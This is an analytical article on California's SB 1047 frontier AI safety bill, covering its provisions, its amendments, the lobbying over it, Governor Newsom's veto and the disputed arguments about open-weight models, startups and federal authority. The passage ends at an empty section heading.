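# Why the campaign against California's SB 1047 succeeded

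## What would SB 1047 have done, and what reasons did Newsom give for the veto?

California Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was intended to keep the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties or disasters of similar size. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. He argued that the state should act partly because Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, after months of lobbying from both sides. People who followed the fight still disagree about why he vetoed it, partly because they disagree about what the bill contained.

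### Whom the bill covered and what it required

The bill would have imposed duties on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the existing model further on additional data, would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A startup that adapted someone else's model for less would not have been a "developer" under the bill. The original developer, however, would have had to test what the model might be able to do after others modified it.

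From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation counts every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

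Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. Newspapers often called the shutdown ability a "kill switch". The bill's term, "full shutdown", covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

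Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for much beyond testing.

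Other duties ran on after release:

- an independent audit every year from 2026, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior
- a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of any safety incident that raised the risk of critical harm, such as stolen model weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request
- protection for employees who warned the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, even about a model too small to be covered

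The attorney general would have mainly enforced the law and could have sued for damages and court orders. The largest fines would have applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model that barely exceeded the $100 million threshold. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies.

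### From introduction to passage

The bill changed a good deal on the way. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the legislature's action log, lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The main changes were these:

- Early April: in the version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee, computing power above 10^26 operations was enough to bring a model under the bill. Lawmakers added the $100 million condition later.
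- Later in April: the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an amended text, replaced a "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption". Developers could claim it if they could reasonably rule out that a model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability.
- 20 June: the privacy committee of the California State Assembly removed that exemption. It also put the planned regulator, a Frontier Model Division, under a board, allowed updates to the definition of a covered model from 2027, and added outside audits from 2028.
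- 19 August: Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, following criticism from industry. The text now asked for "reasonable care" where it had once asked for "reasonable assurance".
- 22 August: lawmakers made their last amendments. By then the start of audits had moved forward from 2028 to 2026, so the bill had not softened on every point.

The two sides did not divide neatly into industry and everyone else.

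- For: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode, which co-sponsored the bill; the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Elon Musk; and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.
- Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz; the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun; and several Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren.

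Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shifted toward lukewarm support for the bill during the summer, even though the bill would have regulated it. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

The Assembly voted 48 to 16 for the bill on 28 August, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Seven of the 16 no votes came from Democrats, and two Republicans voted yes. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported 41 votes in favor. That was probably an early tally, since 41 is the minimum for a majority in the 80-seat house.

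The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1 and accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to the log copied by FastDemocracy. Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine over the summer, while the bill's author was making concessions.

### The veto message, reason by reason

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols had to be adopted, and that bad actors had to face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown ability, the incident reports, the whistleblower rules or the fines. His objections were about which models the bill singled out and the evidence for that choice.

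Newsom first objected that SB 1047 chose which models to regulate by their cost and the number of computations used to develop them. He thought this was the wrong test, and said the key question was whether regulation should depend on those criteria or on a system's actual risks.

He then argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill's text partly supports him. The agency could have lowered the operation count, but a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. Still, this is an argument for covering more models, and a strange reason for covering none unless one believes that a partial law would have stopped people from looking for danger in the models it left out.

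Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, in critical decisions, or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. The duties did attach to the model rather than its use, so a company whose enormous model only summarized emails would have needed the same protocol as one whose model ran laboratory equipment. Wiener had a reason for this design, since a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model cannot know every use people will find for it. The protocol would also have covered the same narrow list of harms in every case.

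By these two complaints, the bill was both too narrow, because it missed small models, and too broad, because it covered harmless uses of large ones. A law that addressed both would have classified systems by risk and use, and would probably have covered many more companies, including some of the small ones whose interests opponents said they were defending.

Newsom wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology, and he called adaptability "critical". The bill was more adaptable than he acknowledged in his message. It provided for yearly updates to the operation counts, and the governor would have appointed five of the nine board members who had to approve them.

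His call for evidence is harder to assess because he did not say what finding would have been enough. He wrote that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which seems to mean a study of how fast the abilities and dangers of AI are developing. He pointed to his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure and to work at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose guidance the bill would already have required developers to consider.

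A later committee analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence through test records, audits and incident reports.

Newsom was more open to state action than many of the bill's opponents. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". His stated reasons for the veto therefore did not include federal authority.

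Newsom also did not mention startups or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, in his veto message, although opponents had campaigned on both. He wrote about innovation in general terms, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against curtailing the innovation that serves the public good.

### What Newsom announced the same day

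Newsom did not present the veto as a refusal to regulate. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting with the trajectory analysis he had found lacking. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its report the following year, and it informed later legislation.

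Newsom also signed SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which required the state's emergency services office to analyze threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. The office was already studying the energy sector with frontier AI companies, and Newsom told it to study the water sector the next year and communications soon after. SB 896 was closer to the subject of SB 1047 than anything else he announced that day, but it assigned the work to a state agency and imposed no comparable requirements on developers.

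His office also said he had signed 17 generative AI bills in the previous 30 days, though its own list has 18. One requires developers to post information about their training data. Others deal with election deepfakes, sexually explicit fakes, digital replicas of performers, and health insurers' use of AI to review treatment. Most regulate a particular use or a known harm, which is at least consistent with what Newsom wrote about risk and context.

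Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from Wiener's State Senate office.

The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 of 40 needed for an override. It had passed the Assembly with 48, six short of the 54 needed, although 15 members had not voted. The 30 November deadline passed without an override.

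Before the veto, opponents had won amendments but lost every committee and floor vote on the bill since February. Their campaign succeeded only because Newsom vetoed the bill, though he said he shared its purpose and criticized almost none of the duties it imposed. His published reasons therefore have not settled why he vetoed it, and people have looked for other explanations.

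## Did lobbying and political access decide the outcome?

Many of the bill's supporters never believed Newsom's stated reasons. They thought he had given in to pressure from technology companies, investors and senior Democrats to veto the bill. Four writers, all more or less on the bill's side, set out this explanation.

The bluntest account was *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which Shakeel Hashim published in his AI newsletter, Transformer. Garrison Lovely, a journalist working on a book about the politics of AI, blamed the veto on an industry pressure campaign in his Jacobin article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). The blogger Scott Alexander relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters and said he was telling their version. Michaël Trazzi, who released a half-hour documentary about the bill in 2025, was the least partisan. He thought opponents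 had spread false claims, but he also met many startup founders who were sincerely worried about open-source AI.

Accounts differ on whose pressure mattered. Hashim stressed wealthy donors and Newsom's hopes of becoming president. Lovely, writing in The Guardian in October 2024, thought the "death knell probably came from" Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives. Alexander considered the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz the loudest and most confrontational opponent, but suspected that others had more political influence. Trazzi started with the firm and traced how its arguments reached more powerful people.

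### The route from Andreessen Horowitz to Pelosi

Trazzi compared the public letters opposing the bill. It seemed to him that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, had repeated Andreessen Horowitz's talking points, and that members of Congress, and then Pelosi, had repeated them after her.

The order of events is consistent with lobbying having affected the outcome. On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a Q&A in which Anjney Midha (2024) claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. He also predicted that the bill would crush open-source research and urged Californians to call their Assembly members. On 2 August, the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

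Four days later, Li (2024) argued against the bill in a Fortune op-ed. The next day, 7 August, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, promoted the op-ed in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the same day. On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Pelosi soon issued her own statement. Hashim and Lovely report in a joint article, *Lies and deception*, that OpenAI later cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress in its own letter against the bill.

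By late August, each new opponent could point to an earlier one. Pelosi, for example, cited both the congressional letter and Li, whom she called "California's top AI academic and researcher" (quoted in Lovely, *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*).

The link between the firm and Li is harder to establish. Hashim and Lovely's main example is the "kill switch", which they thought Andreessen Horowitz had misdescribed, with Li repeating the error. Li wrote that it would "devastate the open-source community". But in its letter of 2 August, the firm mostly made a different argument, that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. It mentioned only in a passage about penalties that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. Li may have picked up the point there or from the firm's other publicity,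 or she may have thought of it herself, since it is an obvious worry for anyone who builds on other people's models.

Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), is closer to Li's op-ed. She wrote that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", one day after Li predicted devastation. Like Andreessen Horowitz, she cited a report in The Verge that Meta would withhold a model from Europe. But the firm seems unlikely to have written much of the rest. Lofgren complained that the bill largely ignored discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs, and she supported its whistleblower protections.

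The clearest case of copying is by Lofgren's own colleagues. She wrote that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical dangers while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks like misinformation". The eight members used the same phrase a week later, as the extracts in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) show.

They also repeated the disputed claim that developers would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Writing for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Sunny Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require developers to follow it. The claim appears in Lofgren's letter of 7 August in almost the same words, but not in the letter Andreessen Horowitz had sent Wiener five days earlier, so Lofgren's office is the more likely source.

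Gandhi thought the members were echoing the industry's talking points, perhaps unintentionally. The members and the industry probably had some contact. According to The Guardian, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the congressional letter. That suggests the firm knew someone who had an early copy, but it doesn't show that the firm wrote the letter.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) gave their own account in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August. Anna Eshoo represented part of Silicon Valley. They said they had relied on the science committee's Democratic staff, and that their staff talked constantly with academics, civil society groups, companies, open-source developers and venture capitalists. They praised Wiener's latest amendments but still opposed the bill, partly because they thought states should leave the subject to Congress.

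Other opponents did not obviously need the firm's help. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that it favored AI regulation but feared this bill would shut out people who build on open-source models. San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

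Pelosi and the eight members mattered more for who they were than for their arguments. Members of Congress seldom take sides on a bill in their state legislature. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described the members' letter as a rare move, and Lofgren had told Wiener that she rarely contacted the legislature about state bills. Trazzi thought Pelosi had never opposed members of her own party in this way. Newsom, a Democrat, could veto a Democrat's bill and point to nine House Democrats from California who agreed with him.

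### Investments, donations and relatives

Supporters also alleged that several of these opponents had conflicts of interest. Li's is the most direct, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Hashim and Lovely pointed out that her op-ed did not disclose the investment. It should have, since readers took her for a disinterested academic. But the investment does not prove that she wrote the op-ed to please the firm, since she had spent years in a research community where many people dislike restrictions on sharing models.

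When Newsom put Li on his expert panel, supporters of the bill objected that she had her own startup. She replied, in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), that it would be "ironic" to design safeguards without the people building AI. She added that if startup leaders had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who she said had the most say.

Lofgren's daughter is a lawyer at Google, which opposed the bill. Reporters discovered the daughter's job in 2021, and a watchdog group then asked Pelosi to have Lofgren step back from antitrust oversight. Eshoo and Representative Ro Khanna, who both later signed the letter to Newsom, defended her. Lovely, who recounts this in The Guardian, also found that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in industry contributions, nearly $1 million of it from Google.

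Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such totals normally combine gifts from employees and political action committees. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live. The members would have heard a great deal from the industry even without the donations.

The allegations about Pelosi concern her husband's investments and her daughter's career. Lovely reported, citing Pelosi's 2023 financial disclosure, that her husband held between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson responded that she owned no stocks and had no part in the transactions. It is also unclear how much a California safety law would have moved the share prices of such large companies. Alexander also raised the investments, but he labeled the idea conspiratorial and contrasted it with the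 "boring explanation" that Pelosi represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors in technology.

Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's House seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Politico reported that many people saw Pelosi's statement against the bill as an attempt to undercut him. Pelosi told KQED that her position "has nothing to do with elections". The rivalry made the suspicion reasonable, but given her constituents, Pelosi might well have opposed the bill whoever had written it.

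### Access to the governor

Several opponents were close to Newsom. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic megadonor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. According to Alexander, Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and rallied other technology leaders against the recall. Alexander inferred that Newsom owed Conway favors.

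However, Hashim lists Conway's stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which mildly favored it by the end. Alexander admitted he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much.

None of these accounts reports what Newsom and Conway said to each other, or what Kinney did for his fee. Neither Hashim's Transformer article nor Lovely's Guardian article gives either side's total lobbying expenses. More than 150 organizations and individuals registered opposition, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. This count gives a small trade group the same weight as Google, and it partly measures how well each side organized.

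Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had campaigned most forcefully against the bill, later told Fortune (2024) that "clearly I've got a bias" as a venture capitalist. He also said he was tired of investors taking the lead in the debate over regulation.

### Why the same pressure failed in the legislature

An explanation of the veto based on lobbying must also account for why lawmakers passed the bill despite facing much of the same campaign. Politico reported that Lofgren wrote to Rivas and personally urged other lawmakers to vote no. The Assembly then passed the bill by three to one, less than two weeks after Pelosi had come out against it.

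Part of the answer is how few people opponents had to persuade. To stop the bill in the legislature, they had to win over most of a committee or deny it a majority in one of the houses. Once it passed, they had to persuade only the governor, and they could concentrate on the people he listened to. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who shelved his own social media bill that year after amendments weakened it, told Pluribus News that the technology lobby was confident of its relationships at "very specific pain points" in the process. He was talking about a committee, but the point applies even more to a governor, who decides alone.

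Newsom also had to consider the state budget, which a legislator voting for a popular bill could leave to others. California's income tax revenue rises and falls with the tech industry, and the state had recently gone from a huge surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was "actually quite risk-averse" and unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially from the tech industry.

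Newsom may also have had a presidential campaign in mind. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run in the next four to eight years. Hashim made the same argument. It is plausible, but the timing weakens it. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, and KQED's *California Blinks* noted that Newsom's own ambitions were presumably on hold, so he would have been protecting a campaign that might not begin until 2032.

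Newsom seems to have leaned toward a veto early, which is the strongest evidence against a simple lobbying explanation. In May, before Midha's Q&A and three months before the congressional letter, he warned an audience at an AI event against chasing "a shiny object" and overregulating, according to CalMatters. He said in the same speech that California had "an obligation to lead", so he had not ruled out signing the bill. He had also used similar arguments about competitiveness when he rejected limits on self-driving trucks. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto, and Politico called it one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year".

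Newsom's friendships point the same way, though it is unclear whether they shaped his views or resulted from them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, told the newspaper that Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation'" and that he thought even smart regulation got in its way.

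Other states had a similar split between lawmakers and governors. Pluribus News reported that Colorado's Jared Polis had reluctantly signed a broad AI bill, and that Connecticut's Ned Lamont had effectively killed one by threatening a veto. Both are Democrats, and their reluctance didn't depend on a statement from Pelosi. Governors may be more cautious than legislators about regulating an industry they want to attract or keep.

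Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with him while the bill was moving through the legislature. When he amended the bill in August, partly to improve its chances with Newsom, he had to guess at the governor's objections. Both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily during the month he had the bill. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have heard so many industry warnings that a veto looked like the safer choice.

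Kousser's account doesn't depend on a bribe, threat or favor, but it still gives lobbying a large role. On this evidence, the campaign probably did less to change Newsom's mind than to make him feel safe issuing a veto he already found attractive. Nobody outside his office can rule out that he would have signed the bill, despite disliking it, without opposition from Pelosi, the House Democrats and the donors.

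### What the supporters had on their side

The supporters had resources too, starting with public opinion. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters backed the bill. Lovely counted six statewide polls that presented arguments for and against the bill and found strong majorities in favor. He also cited a national poll in September in which 80 percent of Americans thought Newsom should sign it. Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of these polls. Opponents released their own poll, which Alexander thought was so loaded that it amounted to asking people whether they liked a terrible bill.

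The fairest poll was conducted in September, when pollsters sympathetic to the bill worked with an opponent to word the arguments against it. By Alexander's account, 62 percent of Californians supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was well below the highest levels found in other polls, but still a comfortable majority.

A governor could not learn from these polls how many people would remember the bill at the next election. Most respondents had probably never heard of it until a pollster described it to them, while Conway and Benioff already knew about it.

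The bill's better-known backers also had limited influence. More than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies endorsed it, which gave it technical credibility, but three of the best-known AI companies opposed it. Elon Musk's endorsement on 26 August undercut the claim that only enemies of technology wanted the bill. But he called the decision "a tough call", and because he was then campaigning for Donald Trump, a Democratic governor had little reason to oblige him.

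More than a hundred actors urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and so did their union, SAG-AFTRA. Alexander reads the union's letter as mostly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their work. Newsom had already given the actors much of what they wanted by signing the digital-replica bills that month, so he could veto SB 1047 with fairly little political damage.

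## Did the arguments about open source, startups and federal authority persuade the governor?

The bill's opponents explained the veto more simply, saying that they had the better arguments and Newsom agreed with them. That week, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote "We won!" in his newsletter piece *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). Ng thought SB 1047 made the basic mistake of regulating a technology rather than its applications, and he approvingly quoted Newsom's call for empirical evidence. But he thanked organizers as well as people who had argued the case. For example, Garry Tan had organized the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill, and Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians".

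Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, attributed the veto to the reasons Newsom gave. In *California's AI Act Vetoed*, published in Communications of the ACM, she wrote that scientists had no consensus about the dangers and that AI laws should rest on evidence of actual or imminent harms, "not conjecture". Newsom could hardly have settled the matter by deferring to experts, because they disagreed. Nine days after Fortune published Li's op-ed against the bill, Yoshua Bengio called the bill "technically sound" in the same magazine.

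*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, was more sympathetic to the bill. It suggested that the bill attracted so much hostility partly because the first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, complained in the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that the bill's supporters had been too slow to change it. He said critics kept repeating themselves because supporters would not touch the core provisions until the end. By late August some of the familiar criticisms no longer applied, so the date of each claim matters.

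### Open-weight models

Li objected to the "kill switch" because she thought programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models that someone might delete. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control.

Marcus was right about the final bill, and probably about the version Li was criticizing. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a June amendment exempted models available under a license that the owner did not grant case by case, which describes most open licenses. The July wording was less clear. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter of 2 August that the shutdown duty now covered every original model, wherever it was, because only "derivatives" had to be under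 the developer's control for the duty to apply.

However, the final text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. If the July text did too, downloaded copies were already exempt. The August amendments removed the doubt by applying the limit to original models too. Li's claim was therefore false by the time the bill reached Newsom. After the veto, Ball acknowledged that the drafters had removed the kill switch for open models.

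The argument about liability was harder to dismiss, because the duty of reasonable care extended to versions that other people had modified. Meta, the best-known publisher of large open-weight models at the time, cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had read the bill as effectively banning open versions of much more capable systems. Ball told him and colleagues that he found it very hard to imagine how such versions could comply in three or four years' time.

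Many academics were worried too. Ion Stoica of Berkeley was the first of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, partly on the ground that the bill would stifle open-source development. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought the amendments had reduced the harm but that compliance would still be "a significant burden", according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

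The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported before the veto that Wiener pointed to changes he had already made for open-source developers, including the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the amendments that limited key duties to models under the developer's control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went further in his *Guide to SB 1047* and called the shutdown rule a special exemption for open models. He thought the exemption could be dangerous, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

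Supporters also said that developers already owed the duty of care. Under the common law of torts, people can sue a company whose carelessness harms them. Kohler and Klaus thought the amended bill mainly clarified what developers had to do to meet that duty.

But the bill would have gone beyond existing law by letting the attorney general seek a court order before anyone was hurt. The final text would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for breaking the law or shifted it to a model's users, so Meta could not have relied on a disclaimer in its license. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that contracts do much to limit software developers' liability today. Meta might have tested its models more thoroughly and still released them, or it might have kept the best ones to itself. Nobody could know which in September 2024, but it was reasonable to expect that some companies would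 release less.

### Startups and the threat of jail

Li also feared for "little tech", and startups made a more alarming version of this argument. In a letter organized by Y Combinator, dozens of founders claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Hashim and Lovely reported in *Lies and deception*. Wiener called the idea "completely and utterly untrue" in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

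The bill at the time required developers to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury. By July, according to Andreessen Horowitz, they also had to describe in the certificate the critical harms their models might reasonably cause and the risk that their safety protocols would fail to prevent them. An executive who lied could, in theory, have gone to prison, so Wiener's denial was slightly too strong. But the founders' claim was false, because honestly failing to foresee a misuse would not have been perjury.

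The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would have to judge vague risks and would fear prosecution if they left one out. It said their lawyers would therefore tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less useful. The criticism was fair, but lawmakers removed the clause in August. Even *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a very hostile blog post, accepted that criminal liability for researchers was gone.

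Midha's claim that developers would have to prove a negative was also exaggerated. Under the bill, "reasonable assurance" did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". By August Midha's own firm was quoting that definition, though it did so to make a separate objection that the standard was vague.

The firm's letter was also unreliable about which companies the bill covered:

- It claimed that the training costs of early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, and its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, and startups also spend money on salaries, data and failed experiments.
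- It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. In the final text, the definition of a derivative determined how far the original developer's duties extended and imposed none on the person who made the changes.
- It complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was true when the firm wrote it, since the July text set only a number of operations. Lawmakers added the $10 million minimum two weeks later.

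Li also worried about universities. She acknowledged that their models were below the threshold but argued that they might exceed it if public investment grew. The final text applied only to nongovernmental bodies, so public universities such as Berkeley were arguably exempt whatever the size of their models.

### A $2 million fine-tune

To understand the remaining disagreement about startups, suppose one downloads a covered model and spends $2 million training it further to process insurance claims. Under the final bill it would not have been a developer, because it spent less than the $10 million minimum. It would not have needed a safety protocol, a shutdown system, an auditor or a yearly statement, and the attorney general could not have fined it for lacking them. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says such a company "has no obligations under the bill". People could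 still have sued it under ordinary law if its product harmed them.

The company that trained the original model would have kept the duties. Before release, that company would have had to test what other people's modifications might do and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. If the startup's version later helped someone attack a power grid, the attorney general could have sued the original developer for failing to take that care. But the original developer would not have needed the ability to shut down the startup's copy.

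The bill's definition of a derivative included smaller fine-tunes only if they cost more than $10 million, so a $2 million fine-tune fell outside that part of the definition. Mowshowitz nevertheless read the bill as holding the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes. A court would probably have agreed, since the testing duty covered all later modifications and the original model could itself have "materially enabled" the harm.

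The bill could still have hurt the startup, which depends on a company like Meta to keep publishing models. Meta could not have used its license to pass liability under the bill on to the startup. If Meta had judged the risk too great and kept its next model private, the startup would have had to stay with an older model or pay for access to a closed one, which Ball considers much less flexible to fine-tune. So a founder could sincerely fear the bill even though Wiener was right that it placed no duties on the founder's company.

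In a later post on the veto, Mowshowitz noted that the share prices of Nvidia and other large technology companies barely moved on 17 September, when the bill's chances of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket. They barely moved after the veto either. Investors apparently did not expect the bill to do much harm to the AI industry as a whole. But Nvidia's share price is weak evidence of whether a small company would have lost its supply of free models.

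### Safety rules as a job for Congress

*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Lofgren's argument that work on catastrophic risks "should be conducted at a federal level". According to Samuelson, OpenAI also thought that Congress should handle dangers to national security. This view concerns who should govern, so nobody can refute it by quoting the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally burden trade between states. It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which most of the justices supported weighing such burdens against local benefits. But the Court rejected the challenge in that case, which concerned a California law on pork.

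The firm also said that the bill required no connection with California, so developers could avoid it by moving away. Ball, by contrast, understood the bill to cover any company that distributed a model or employed someone in California. In his view, this made it "approximately federal" and gave members of Congress a legitimate reason to get involved. Wiener agreed about its reach and told Fortune that the threat of companies leaving was a "tired argument", since the rules would apply to anyone serving Californians. The final definition of a developer did not mention doing business in the state, so a court might have had to decide how far the bill reached. But if Ball and Wiener were right, a company that still wanted Californian customers could not have avoided the bill by leaving the state.

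Supporters could reply that the bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it or where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. They could also ask when Congress would act. After the veto, Wiener complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who disliked the idea of a patchwork of state laws, told Rozenshtein and colleagues that members of Congress who had opposed the bill on these grounds should now "prove it" by passing legislation.

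Samuelson thought national rules would be best in principle. But she expected the Trump administration to pay less attention to AI's systemic risks than Biden's had, so she concluded that maybe California should lead.

### Size as a measure of risk

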